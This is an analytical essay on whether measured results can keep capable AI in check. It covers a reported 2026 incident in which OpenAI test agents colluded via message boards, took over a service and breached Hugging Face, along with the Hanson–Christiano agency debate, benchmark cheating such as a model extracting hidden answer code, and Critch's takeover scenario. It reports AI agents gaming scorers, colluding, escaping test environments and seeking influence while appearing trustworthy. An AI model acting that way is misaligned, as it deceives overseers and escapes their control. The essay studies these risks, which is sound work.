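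Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several earlier warnings that OpenAI missed or didn't act on. One of its teams saw agents using a message board in May. In late June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop the run. In early July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over the shared software service, so it rebuilt the service and resumed testing on July 7. The agents had a new message board by the next day. Automatic detection worked in June and early July, but the people who received the warnings didn't understand what the agents were doing together.

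### The optimist's and the pessimist's readings

An optimist can point out that OpenAI had removed the protections its customers get. OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, unusual persistence and messages between agents all at once. It also reports that a reviewing model available in its coding product would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. The agents never managed to deceive the scorer during the period outsiders examined, and Hugging Face found that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared to be linked to the tests. On this reading, engineers found a dangerous combination of conditions and can now avoid it. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* likewise recommends familiar remedies, such as isolating systems that run code and limiting what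 each credential can access.

A pessimist sees the same list as ordinary commercial conditions. Customers pay for agents that persist and cooperate, and some of the work they assign will be impossible as specified. Even a hundredfold reduction in bad behaviour may not be enough at this scale. If each of the 700 attackers had decided alone, about seven would remain, and it took only one agent to start the message board and one to find the exposed credentials. A score to raise and other agents willing to help were enough, without a hostile long-term goal or a human with bad intentions.

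The evidence doesn't establish how a market of competing AI services would behave. All the agents belonged to one developer and were taking the same test, so none had a commercial reason to expose another. Services from rival companies might report one another's misconduct, or they might cooperate whenever both stood to gain. The outside investigators focused on seven days in July and could not run the main model themselves. They also had to let OpenAI redact non-public information, although they reported no disagreement over important redactions.

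Later events make the "outlier" description harder to defend. California sued OpenAI on November 16. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint alleges that the company admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 cases. No court has tested the claim, and the figure doesn't mean there were 80 successful attacks. The complaint also describes an agent that escaped its test environment on September 20, after OpenAI had tightened security and shortly before it paused work on its most capable models. OpenAI allegedly detected the escape within minutes but let the training run continue for two more hours. If that account is right, OpenAI had become much faster at noticing such failures than it was in July but was still slow to stop them.

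## Hanson against Christiano: whether measured results can keep capable AI in check

The agents that attacked Hugging Face prioritized a passing score over the task it was meant to measure. Seven years earlier, Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* described a society with the same problem, in which companies, police forces and governments use AI to improve their figures until the figures no longer mean much. Hanson replied in April 2019 that people have always relied on agents they couldn't fully observe, and that economists know a good deal about how badly this can go. He and Christiano disagree about whether people can use measured results to control systems more capable than themselves.

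### How proxies stop working

Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages, see which ones work and repeat them. Trial and error suits any goal whose results appear quickly and are easy to measure. It is much less useful for helping Bob work out whether Alice deserves his vote. No quick measurement shows whether he reached the right answer, so the helper has to understand why the help works.

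Christiano argues that machine learning will widen this gap, because it lets developers search through far more strategies than people could try by hand. He expects AI to reduce reported crime faster than it prevents crime, and to raise people's reported satisfaction faster than it improves their lives. For a while the figures and the reality may improve together. Eventually, he expects, companies will find it easiest to raise profits further by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces will suppress complaints, and investors who want to improve the world will be surrounded by advisers who persuade them that they are succeeding.

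Christiano expects people to notice some of this and respond with better measures and bans on the worst abuses, and he expects these corrections to work at first. But as the economy becomes more complex, designing the corrections becomes too hard for people, so they give that job to AI as well and again have to judge it by something they can measure. For example, a regulator might train a system to detect manipulative advertising using cases that people recognise as manipulation. The system would then be least reliable at detecting the kinds that people find hardest to recognise.

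There may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. In Christiano's story, people really do get richer for some time, and well-informed observers disagree about whether the overall trend is good. Some countries slow down, but they quickly fall behind economically and militarily.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, raised a historical objection that Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson report in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020). Since the industrial revolution, societies have used more proxies and pursued them harder, yet life has kept getting better. This is good evidence that people can live with imperfect measures. However, it comes from a period when the people who corrected the measures were about as capable as the people who gamed them, and Christiano worries that this will change.

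### How influence-seeking systems could take over

In the other half of Christiano's story, AI systems try to expand their own influence, as corrupt bureaucrats and growth-obsessed companies do. Training tries out a huge number of variations and keeps those that score well. If people give more influence to systems that score well, a system that seeks influence has a strong reason to score well too. People then can't tell from the score whether a system is seeking influence or simply doing what they want.

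Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce systems that seek influence. Many different goals would give a system reason to seek it, and far fewer would match what its developers intended. But developers change systems gradually, so they might arrive at one that does roughly the right thing before any system is sophisticated enough to gain influence by pretending to. He finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

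Such systems could be difficult to remove. If people promote whichever systems seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to gain influence. Inspectors need to understand something that the system they inspect does not, so once AI systems are more sophisticated than people, the inspectors must also be AI systems, and they too may be seeking influence. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack faced a mild version of this problem when they had to rely on a model that had taken part in the attack.

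For a long time, influence-seeking systems would behave well, because good behaviour would bring them more work and trust. Occasionally one would fail badly, such as an automated company stealing its customers' money. People might fix these small failures so well that they never saw a medium-sized one that could warn them.

In Christiano's scenario, the catastrophe comes once people depend on AI so heavily that they couldn't recover if many systems failed together. A war or a serious cyberattack might disable some systems, which would put others in conditions unlike any in their training, and some of those would fail too. Influence-seeking systems would then gain more by holding power after the collapse than by cooperating with the institutions that existed before it. Christiano also describes a quieter version, in which military leaders give an order and find that the automated forces ignore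 it.

None of this requires a single dominant system. Christiano argues that an economy of many interacting systems would give influence-seekers more opportunities, but he concedes to Drexler's side that building systems from parts people understand might prevent influence-seekers from appearing.

### Hanson's case from the economics of agency

In economics, a principal delegates a task to an agent, which may be a person, a company or an AI system. The principal usually can't see everything the agent knows and does, so the agent can earn an agency rent, a gain beyond its cost of doing the work. The principal may also get less of what they want, which Hanson calls agency failure.

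In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), Hanson argues that Christiano's story is about agency failure on an enormous scale, and that it doesn't fit what economists know about agents. He had spent years making a similar objection to Yudkowsky, telling him that the idea of one AI suddenly taking over the world conflicts with what economists know about growth. If an economy does twice as much, Hanson argues, it is reasonable to expect agents to earn about twice the rent and principals to lose about twice as much potential value, but both sides still gain. Christiano's story requires the losses to grow so much faster than the benefits that people end up worse off than if they had never used AI.

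According to Hanson, economists have found many things that make agency harder:

- Agents have more relevant information and actions that neither principals nor other agents can see.
- Information about results is noisier, or results depend more on luck and less on effort.
- Principals and agents are more impatient or more afraid of risk.
- Agents are harder to replace, or find it easier to coordinate with one another.
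- Principals can threaten more extreme outcomes.

The agent's intelligence isn't on the list. Economists typically assume that agents are perfectly rational, and so as smart as an agent could be, yet their models still tend to produce modest rents. Hanson asks readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch who needs advisers to manage the kingdom. He suspects the child would be better off with smarter advisers. He concludes that anyone who thinks AI is radically different should have to argue for it.

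Advanced AI would change several items on Hanson's list, some for the better and some for the worse. Developers can copy a model, so a particular copy is easy to replace. They can also record far more of what an AI system does than an employer can of what a worker does. But people may not understand the records, and hundreds of the agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated within days. The list therefore doesn't show whether AI agents will be easier or harder to manage than human ones.

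### Where agency rent comes from

A standard textbook model, with illustrative numbers, shows how these rents arise. An owner hires an agent for a project worth 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Working hard costs the agent 10 and gives a 0.9 chance of success, while shirking costs it nothing and gives a 0.5 chance. If the owner could watch the agent, he would pay it 10 for hard work and keep 80 on average.

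But he sees only whether the project succeeded, so he pays a wage *w* for success and nothing for failure. He can't fine the agent for failing because it has nothing to take, a condition economists call limited liability. The agent gains at least as much from hard work as from shirking if

$$0.9w-10\ \geq\ 0.5w,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w\ \geq\ \frac{10}{0.9-0.5}=25$$

At a wage of 25, a hard-working agent earns 22.5 on average. Its effort costs 10, and the other 12.5 is its agency rent. The owner nets 0.9 × (100 − 25) = 67.5, which is less than the 80 he would get with perfect information but more than the 50 he would get by paying nothing and letting the agent shirk.

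Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, asked why agents wouldn't compete until no rent was left. They can't do so in this model, because an agent that accepted less than 25 would gain more by shirking, and the owner knows it. The rent exists because of limited liability. If the owner could pay the agent 12.5 for success and fine it 12.5 for failure, the agent would still be willing to work hard but only just cover its costs.

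Carlier and Davidson point out that competition can also reduce the rent by letting an owner choose the candidate whose work is easiest to check. Because AI systems are easy to copy, he may have many more candidates than an employer has today. This won't help much if the candidates are all copies of the same model, since they would all be equally hard to check.

Greater capability can also help the owner directly. If a better agent can do the same work at a cost of 5, the necessary wage falls to 12.5 and the owner nets 78.75. Hanson expects the young monarch to get this kind of improvement from smarter advisers.

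### What changes when the agent can fake success

Now suppose that a shirking agent can make some failures look like successes. The project still succeeds only half the time when the agent shirks, but the owner sees an apparent success 80% of the time. The owner now has to pay 10/(0.9 − 0.8) = 100 to make hard work worthwhile for the agent, which is the project's full value. He nets nothing from honest work, and the agent's rent rises to 80.

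More generally, let *g* be the chance that a shirking agent appears to succeed. Then the wage the owner must pay, and the rent that results, are

$$w=\frac{10}{0.9-g},\qquad \text{rent}=\frac{10\,g}{0.9-g}$$

| Chance that a shirking agent appears to succeed | Wage needed for honest work | Agent's rent | Owner's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 12.5 | 67.5 |
| 0.6 | 33.3 | 20 | 60 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 35 | 45 |
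| 0.8 | 100 | 80 | 0 |
| 0.9 | No wage is high enough | – | – |

The rent grows slowly at first, then very quickly. An owner who understood this would stop paying for honest work before the chance reached 0.7, because he could get 50 by paying nothing and accepting poor effort.

An owner who doesn't know about the faking would keep paying 25. The agent then earns 20 by faking and only 12.5 by working hard, so it fakes. To the owner, 80% of his projects appear to succeed, so he believes he nets 0.8 × (100 − 25) = 60. In fact he nets 0.5 × 100 − 0.8 × 25 = 30. He has little reason to worry from his own accounts, since 60 isn't far below the 67.5 he expected.

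The agent's intelligence matters here only because of what it lets the agent do. It helps the owner if it makes good work easier and hurts him if it makes faking it easier. How much he loses depends on whether he can detect the faking and stop rewarding it. Hanson is right that perfectly rational agents don't ruin their principals in most economic models, but economists usually decide in advance which actions an agent can take and assume the principal knows what they are.

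The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that an employer may do best to pay a fixed wage when bonuses would draw effort towards whatever is easiest to measure. This is close to Christiano's concern about proxies, so the economics of agency also gives him some support. But a developer can't stop rewarding apparent success in training as easily as an employer can drop a bonus, because those rewards produce much of the system's capability.

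### Whether economists have studied principals who are outmatched

In a comment on Hanson's post, Christiano replied that economists usually assume both the principal and the agent are perfectly rational. A principal who can't follow an agent's reasoning is in much the same position as one who lacks the agent's information, and rents come from hidden information. Rohin Shah added that a rational principal never does worse by delegating, since he could have refused. A model that assumes a rational principal therefore can't show AI making people worse off.

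Hanson replied that only certain kinds of hidden information cause trouble, such as information about an agent's ability and effort, and he saw no obvious reason for smarter agents to have much more of that information. He also said that economists have models of a perfectly rational agent working for a principal with limited rationality, and that these models don't produce huge extra rents. When a reader later asked which models he meant, he linked to literature searches and three papers. The reader found that in all three papers the agent was less rational than the principal, or both were equally limited.

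Carlier and Davidson searched for such models too, and talked to several contract theorists. They found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. One of the theorists, Takuro Yamashita, explained that economists have mostly asked questions that call for a limited agent, such as how companies exploit customers' mistakes. Carlier and Davidson didn't describe their search in enough detail for others to repeat it, and they may have missed some papers. But if there are so few, hardly any economists have studied whether smarter agents are worse, so it means little that they haven't found this.

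They also doubted that existing results would apply to AI, because the conclusions of agency models depend heavily on their exact assumptions. Hanson objected that critics make this complaint about every kind of economic theory. He added that real principals are often unaware of what their agents can do, so economists would have had good reason to include this in their models if it mattered a great deal.

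Carlier and Davidson had asked the economist Daniel Garrett about this. He described a principal who rewards an agent for reducing carbon dioxide and doesn't know that one way of doing so would kill everyone. The principal could end up rewarding the agent for doing that. Garrett thought economists might neglect such cases because the conclusion follows so directly from the assumption, but he warned that their neglect doesn't mean such cases can't happen. Hanson said that a model can be useful even when its conclusions are obvious, as supply and demand shows. Hanson's point is fair, but it doesn't show how often people will overlook something dangerous that an AI system can do.

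### Armstrong's kings and the role of institutions

In May 2019, Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, answered Hanson's example of a young monarch with cases from history. Edward V of England was twelve when his protector, the future Richard III, deposed him and probably had him killed. In Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, the chief minister deposed the ten-year-old King Athitayawong after 36 days. Armstrong argued that agents betray their principals completely when they can get away with it. Economists mostly study markets in which courts and competitors limit how much an agent can take. He argued that without such limits, most of their findings on agency are irrelevant to AI.

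Hanson answered that a few betrayals don't show that smarter agents are worse on average. Armstrong had himself pointed out that many adult rulers lost their thrones to advisers. One of his readers replied that to learn anything about the gap in ability, you would have to compare how often advisers deposed children and how often they deposed adults. Armstrong's examples don't settle that question, but they support his point about institutions. Richard III could depose his nephew without being a genius because he controlled the boy and enough soldiers, and nobody was in a position to stop him.

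Averages may also be the wrong measure. Hanson asks whether a typical principal does worse with a smarter agent. If smarter agents did better work in most cases but far more damage in a few, the average might improve while the chance of a catastrophe rose, and one catastrophe would be enough for Christiano's darker scenario.

Carlier and Davidson partly agree with Hanson about enforcement. They accept that most agency models assume contracts that courts can enforce, and that this assumption fails if AI becomes too powerful for any institution to punish. But they think it holds while AI systems are about as smart as people, and later too if people can use powerful AI to enforce contracts. One of their readers questioned whether legal contracts are the right comparison, because developers direct an AI system by training its goals, and the system follows the goals it has without needing a court.

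That makes the system's goals very important. The economics paper *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) compares the design of an AI system's rewards to an incomplete contract, one that can't cover every situation. A system can follow such a contract exactly and still do something its designer never wanted. Armstrong's problem concerns agents that break the contract, while Christiano's concern about proxies also covers agents that follow it.

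### Relative and absolute losses

Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that his story does not require enormous agency rents. He said AI systems could earn ordinary rents while people became richer in absolute terms, just as Americans gain from China's growth. People would lose influence relative to AI, but they would be worse off in absolute terms only if a conflict followed. Carlier and Davidson give the example of an agent that uses its wages to buy a gun and later shoots the principal, a harm that economists would not count as part of the rent.

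Christiano's answer didn't convince Hanson, who said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, that it had left him "kind of baffled" because he had thought agency failure was the whole point. If Christiano was only worried about a redistribution of wealth, Hanson couldn't see why AI would cause more of it than other large social changes. Hanson's reading of Christiano's original post was reasonable, as Carlier and Davidson acknowledge. Police who suppress complaints and companies that steal from their customers make people worse off in absolute terms, whatever happens to their share of the future.

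Ordinary rents also give AI less influence than Christiano's answer suggests, unless AI systems save much more than people do. In the honest version of the example, the agent gets about 16% of the total gain (12.5 out of 80). If AI systems and people saved the same proportion of their income, AI would never hold more than about 16% of the wealth created this way. If AI systems saved everything and people saved a tenth, the AI share would be about 65%. In a 2023 essay on fears about AI, Hanson assumed similar saving rates and argued that AI wages would stay close to the cost of running the systems, because it is so easy to make more of them.

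AI systems currently own nothing, and their owners collect what the systems earn. Carlier and Davidson suggest that an AI system might take its rent as extra computing power or as influence over people, and note that a system switched off after each task has little chance to save. Hanson and Christiano agree that AI won't become rich just by being intelligent. It has to keep something that its owners don't take. Faking success is one way to do that, and in the example it can raise the agent's share from 16% to 100%.

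### Whether people would notice and stop

Hanson's optimism depends on owners noticing when an AI system is failing them and acting on it. In the 2019 interview, he told AI Impacts that he expected concrete signs of trouble before it was too late to act. In his 2023 essay, he wrote that owners who heavily tested and monitored very profitable AI systems would be quite unlikely to miss a radical change in the systems' values. He was writing about a single AI that suddenly improves itself, but his answer to Christiano needs the same assumption. He also thought that people could resist AI persuasion as they resist advertising, by listening to competing persuaders and asking others whom to trust.

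Carlier and Davidson state the assumption more strongly. They write that if people can't enforce contracts with AI, they "will promptly realise and stop using AIs". A commenter doubted this because people might find the losses small compared with the benefits and carry on. The owner in the example would carry on if the best human worker earned him 20, even if he learned that he was netting 30 rather than 60 with the agent. That would be the right choice for each project, but it could still leave him dependent on a system that deceives him.

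Christiano's strongest reason for doubt is competition. He replied to Hanson that the young monarch is worse off when the king next door gets much smarter advisers. To keep up, the monarch must leave more and more decisions to advisers whose reasoning he can't follow. Given the other's advisers, each ruler is better off having smart advisers of his own, but both lose control. Hanson asked for a model in which two competitors both end up worse off because better agents are available to them. Christiano and Critch also disagree mainly about how strong this pressure would be.

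Hanson also argued that even if AI did cause unusually severe agency problems, there was little point in working on them before anyone knew what the systems would look like. He compared doing so to asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war or social media addiction. At the time, he thought human-level AI was at least a century away. Even if that estimate is right, developers now have real agents to study, so his reason for waiting no longer applies to the problems those agents already cause.

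Researchers have since taken up Hanson's suggestion that agency theory is the right place to start, often with Christiano's worries in mind. In 2023, S. Phelps and R. Ranson gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a simple online shopping task with a conflict of interest, and they described the experiments in a comment on *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*. Agents based on either model sometimes overrode the wishes of the person they were shopping for. GPT-3.5 responded in a more nuanced way to changes in who knew what, while the more capable GPT-4 kept more rigidly to its earlier training. Both models are now old, and a shopping task is weak evidence about systems that could outwit their owners, but the experiments gave no sign of a simple link between capability and betrayal.

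Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses agency economics and the law of agency to analyse systems that carry out complex tasks with little human involvement. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies the same economics to AI systems that secretly pursue their own goals, including systems that take instructions from other AI systems. It argues that economists who design incentives already have terms for several kinds of scheming that AI researchers have only recently named. Hanson can take this as support for his choice of agency theory, but not for his optimism, because these writers use the theory to deal with agents that deceive.

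The Hugging Face incident gives some support to both men. The agents pursued their measure, as Christiano would predict, and another company caught them, as Hanson would predict. But outsiders can notice an attack on a company's servers much more easily than faked success in ordinary work. Software development is a good place to look for faked success, because programmers can compare what a coding agent appears to have achieved with what they find when they review the code.

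## Software development in 2025 and 2026: measured output and human review

Programmers have handed more of their work to AI than most other professions have. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, estimated that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States. Programming is also where measured results should be easiest to trust, because anyone can run a program to see whether it works, and developers' tools record every change, who made it and who approved it.

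A programmer who has finished a change usually submits it as a pull request. Colleagues review it, and someone then merges it into the main code. If the change causes trouble later, they can undo it with another pull request, called a revert.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of doubling their productivity within a year by using AI. The measure was merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

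The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of the rise came from AI, the researchers compared developers' output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that AI increased output by 46%. Two stricter methods gave smaller effects that weren't statistically significant at the 5% level, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

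The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose faster than the total, so engineers didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The researchers couldn't tell how much the added code accomplished.

The target did not reflect a change in how people checked the work. The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that people commented on fell from 39% to 21%. Because the total grew, people still commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that no human reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

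The researchers conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that engineers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and reverts made up a slightly smaller share than before. In the week after merging an AI-written change, an engineer was more likely to submit a bug fix, but also more likely, by about the same amount, to submit a new feature. This suggests that the engineer was busier, not that the change was worse. The researchers warn that these measures miss undetected defects, service failures and code that has become harder to maintain. The merge rate is also a weaker measure of quality once the company approves some changes automatically.

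Showing this required outside researchers with access to private records, who published their results 13 months after the company set the target. Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations that develop AI and found that people typically reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when results are weighted by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes people made with AI closed without an explicit review. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes by four of the five agents it studied drew more comments than changes by humans.

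### From code to finished software

Even an accurate count of pull requests is weak evidence that anyone gets better software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where many programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting autocomplete, then agents that work alongside the developer, then agents that work alone. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a version packaged for users.

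| Measure | Output as a multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the last figure leaves out agents that work alone, because they can't release software themselves. The researchers also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. Overall, more new apps appeared from mid-2025, but their total use in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, didn't rise in any of the four marketplaces. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them.

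Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the human work that each stage still needs, such as review and testing. Their estimates imply an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. If *X* is the AI-assisted output that reaches a stage and *H* the human effort there, a simple version with equal weights is

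$$Y=\left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3}+\tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

When *X* and *H* are both 1, the stage's output is 1. Raising *X* to 2.8 while human effort stays the same raises output to only 1.24, and even an unlimited supply of AI-written code can't raise it above 1.26. The weights are illustrative, but they show why a company that wants more finished software is tempted to take people out of the later stages. The company that He and colleagues studied took people out of review.

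### How well people and AI review code

Spending more time on review doesn't necessarily make it better. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated. Participants looked at the labelled passages for up to 60% longer when the code was complex, yet their eye movements showed no closer reading. The researchers had planted faults in the code but chose not to measure how many the participants found.

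AI reviewers have been tested more directly. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected bugs that people had confirmed and fixed, traced each to the pull request that introduced it, and asked AI systems to review that pull request without telling them it contained a bug. The best system, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs from open-source projects in its top five comments. A model from five months earlier identified 47.7%.

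The best system also found 64.2% of the bugs that people had noticed only after merging the change. This is good evidence for the optimists, because human reviewers had missed them. On private company code, though, performance fell by up to 25.5%, partly because more of the bugs there required knowledge of the wider project. The score doesn't penalise false alarms, and the test can't include bugs that nobody has found.

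Adding AI reviews to human ones may help less than these figures suggest. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which expert developers given AI-generated reviews found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time.

A harder test uses changes that look correct. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) examined 90 AI-written repairs that had passed SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems with automatic tests. Stricter tests and a check of every label showed that 55 of the repairs were wrong. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed all 90 at three levels of effort. The most capable, Opus, accepted 67% of the wrong repairs at low effort and 45% at high effort, and no model accepted a smaller share.

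Across all settings, the reviewers rejected about 9% of the correct repairs. If one repair in six is wrong, and a reviewer accepts 45% of the wrong ones and 91% of the correct ones, about one in eleven of the accepted repairs will still be wrong. Such a review is useful, but it hardly replaces other checks. Two of the three researchers work for a company that makes an AI review tool, so they had little commercial reason to exaggerate the failures. However, they found that for 32 of the 55 wrong repairs, the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked.

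### Benchmarks that marked correct answers wrong

Each SWE-bench task starts from a problem report in an open-source project. A model receives the report and the code from before programmers resolved the problem, and writes a solution. A scorer then runs tests that the model hasn't seen, some to check that the solution works and others to check that it broke nothing else. OpenAI released the Verified version in August 2024, after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 tasks to remove unfair ones.

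Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) withdrew the company's support for the benchmark. OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that staff considered almost impossible, which suggested that its training data had included some of them. In one, the tests required a new setting called "edit_only", which the problem description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it had learned about the setting from the software's release notes during training. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2 and models from Anthropic and Google, and found that all of them had been trained on some of the problems or solutions.

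At least six engineers also reviewed each of 138 problems that an older OpenAI model had often failed. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. Those 82 alone make up 16% of the benchmark, whereas Epoch AI had been confident that only 5% to 10% of it was flawed.

OpenAI had picked problems that its model failed, so the audit was good at finding overly strict tests but bad at finding overly lenient ones. Lenient tests matter more to someone who worries about faked success. Shen and colleagues calculate that 18.6% of the AI solutions that pass the Verified tests fail the stricter ones. In March, METR (2026) reported that project maintainers would refuse to merge about half of the solutions that passed. According to The Decoder, four maintainers from three projects had reviewed 296 AI-written changes. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and,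 unlike human programmers, had no chance to respond to criticism.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Less than a year later, its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken, and OpenAI retracted the recommendation. By then, the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that another evaluator, Artificial Analysis, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

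For this audit, an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, which AI agents and human engineers examined separately. A researcher made the final judgment on the agents' findings. The two reviews agreed on most tasks, but the engineers named lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents. The AI-assisted review therefore missed more of the faults that make AI look better than it is.

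### A time horizon of 11 hours or 270

METR measures AI progress by a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. It estimates this by giving the model tasks that take skilled people anywhere from minutes to many hours. Task length means the time a person would need, so a model with a ten-hour horizon may finish a ten-hour task in minutes.

In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any other public model it had tested using the same method. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR usually counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Excluding them gives 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours because few of the longest tasks remain.

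None of these rules solves the problem, because a model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a failure can therefore understate the model's ability, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. METR noticed the cheating during the evaluation and published all three figures with a warning that none was reliable. To judge how capable the model was, it relied instead on the long-term trend and on other test scores from OpenAI.

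METR found it reassuring that the cheating was so obvious, since this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous behaviour. METR would worry more if later models appeared to misbehave much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A lower cheating rate could therefore mean that models behave better or that they hide misbehaviour better, and Christiano expects a similar ambiguity in systems that people select for seeming trustworthy.

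### What the corrections cost

Optimists can point out that people found all these faults and published them, sometimes damaging their own reputations. OpenAI criticised a benchmark it had helped create and then retracted its advice about the replacement. It also says that better models make such faults easier to find, and the rapid improvement of AI reviewers supports this. In these two audits, OpenAI looks much like Hanson's owner, who watches the results and changes course when they disappoint.

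Pessimists answer that the corrections needed many skilled people. The original screening of SWE-bench Verified took about 5,100 expert reviews and still left at least 82 flawed problems. The two audits needed about 2,200 more reviews. All these reviews covered only about 1,200 programming problems with known solutions, which engineers could test by running the code. An ordinary company can't afford six experts for each task it gives an AI system, and it often uses AI to avoid paying an expert at all.

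### Why law, policy and advice are harder to check

Demirer and colleagues caution that their results may not apply outside software. A programmer can change one line of a failed program and run it again, but a government can't rerun a decade with a different pension law. If unemployment falls after a job-training scheme ends, economists may still argue years later about whether the scheme helped. Bad advice is also harder to undo than a code change once a client has acted on it, for example by selling a house.

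People also disagree more about what counts as a good result in areas such as rent policy and sentencing than they do in software. Shen and colleagues found that even software requests were often ambiguous about what a correct repair had to do. Supporters and opponents of a policy on rents or sentencing want different outcomes, so no test could satisfy both.

Science, where most claims have no automatic tests, provides a small example of the problem. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some were impressed that AI reviewers had read a paper's computer code, which they said human reviewers wouldn't normally open. But one scientist checked an AI reviewer's claim with Claude Code, another AI system.

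Law has one advantage over software in that an opposing lawyer is paid to find mistakes. That helps with documents that end up in a dispute, but most contracts never do, and a badly drafted clause can go unnoticed for years because nobody has a reason to read it closely.

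## Critch against Christiano: how strongly competition between automated companies selects

The software company let human review fall behind while trying to meet one executive's target of doubling its engineers' output. Critch and Christiano disagree about what would happen if every company felt similar pressure from its rivals. Critch thinks competition could take control away from humans even if each AI system serves its owner fairly well, while Christiano thinks competition is a serious danger mainly when the systems don't serve their owners well.

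Competitive selection is the process by which companies, countries or AI systems that gain resources faster come to make up more of the world. Critch and Christiano agree that it happens, but disagree about how much faster a company would grow if it stopped considering what happens to people.

### The production web

Critch's 2021 essay tells one story in several versions. In the main version, companies buy software to help managers make decisions, and it works so well that it replaces the managers, including chief executives. The most automated companies negotiate and deliver fastest. Automated suppliers of materials, construction and electricity begin to trade mostly with one another and with factories whose robots can build almost anything. Eventually they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it.

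Board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve people or only appease them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the companies' facilities are well defended, and people depend on the companies for basic needs. The companies keep using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't, until nobody can survive.

In other versions, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or banks keep up with the automated companies for a while. The ending is the same because the pressure to produce remains, whoever yields to it first. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that continues regardless of who carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. It may be easier to change the whole group's mind than to persuade one person to stay away. Likewise, repairing or shutting down one AI system may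 do little good if its competitors carry on.

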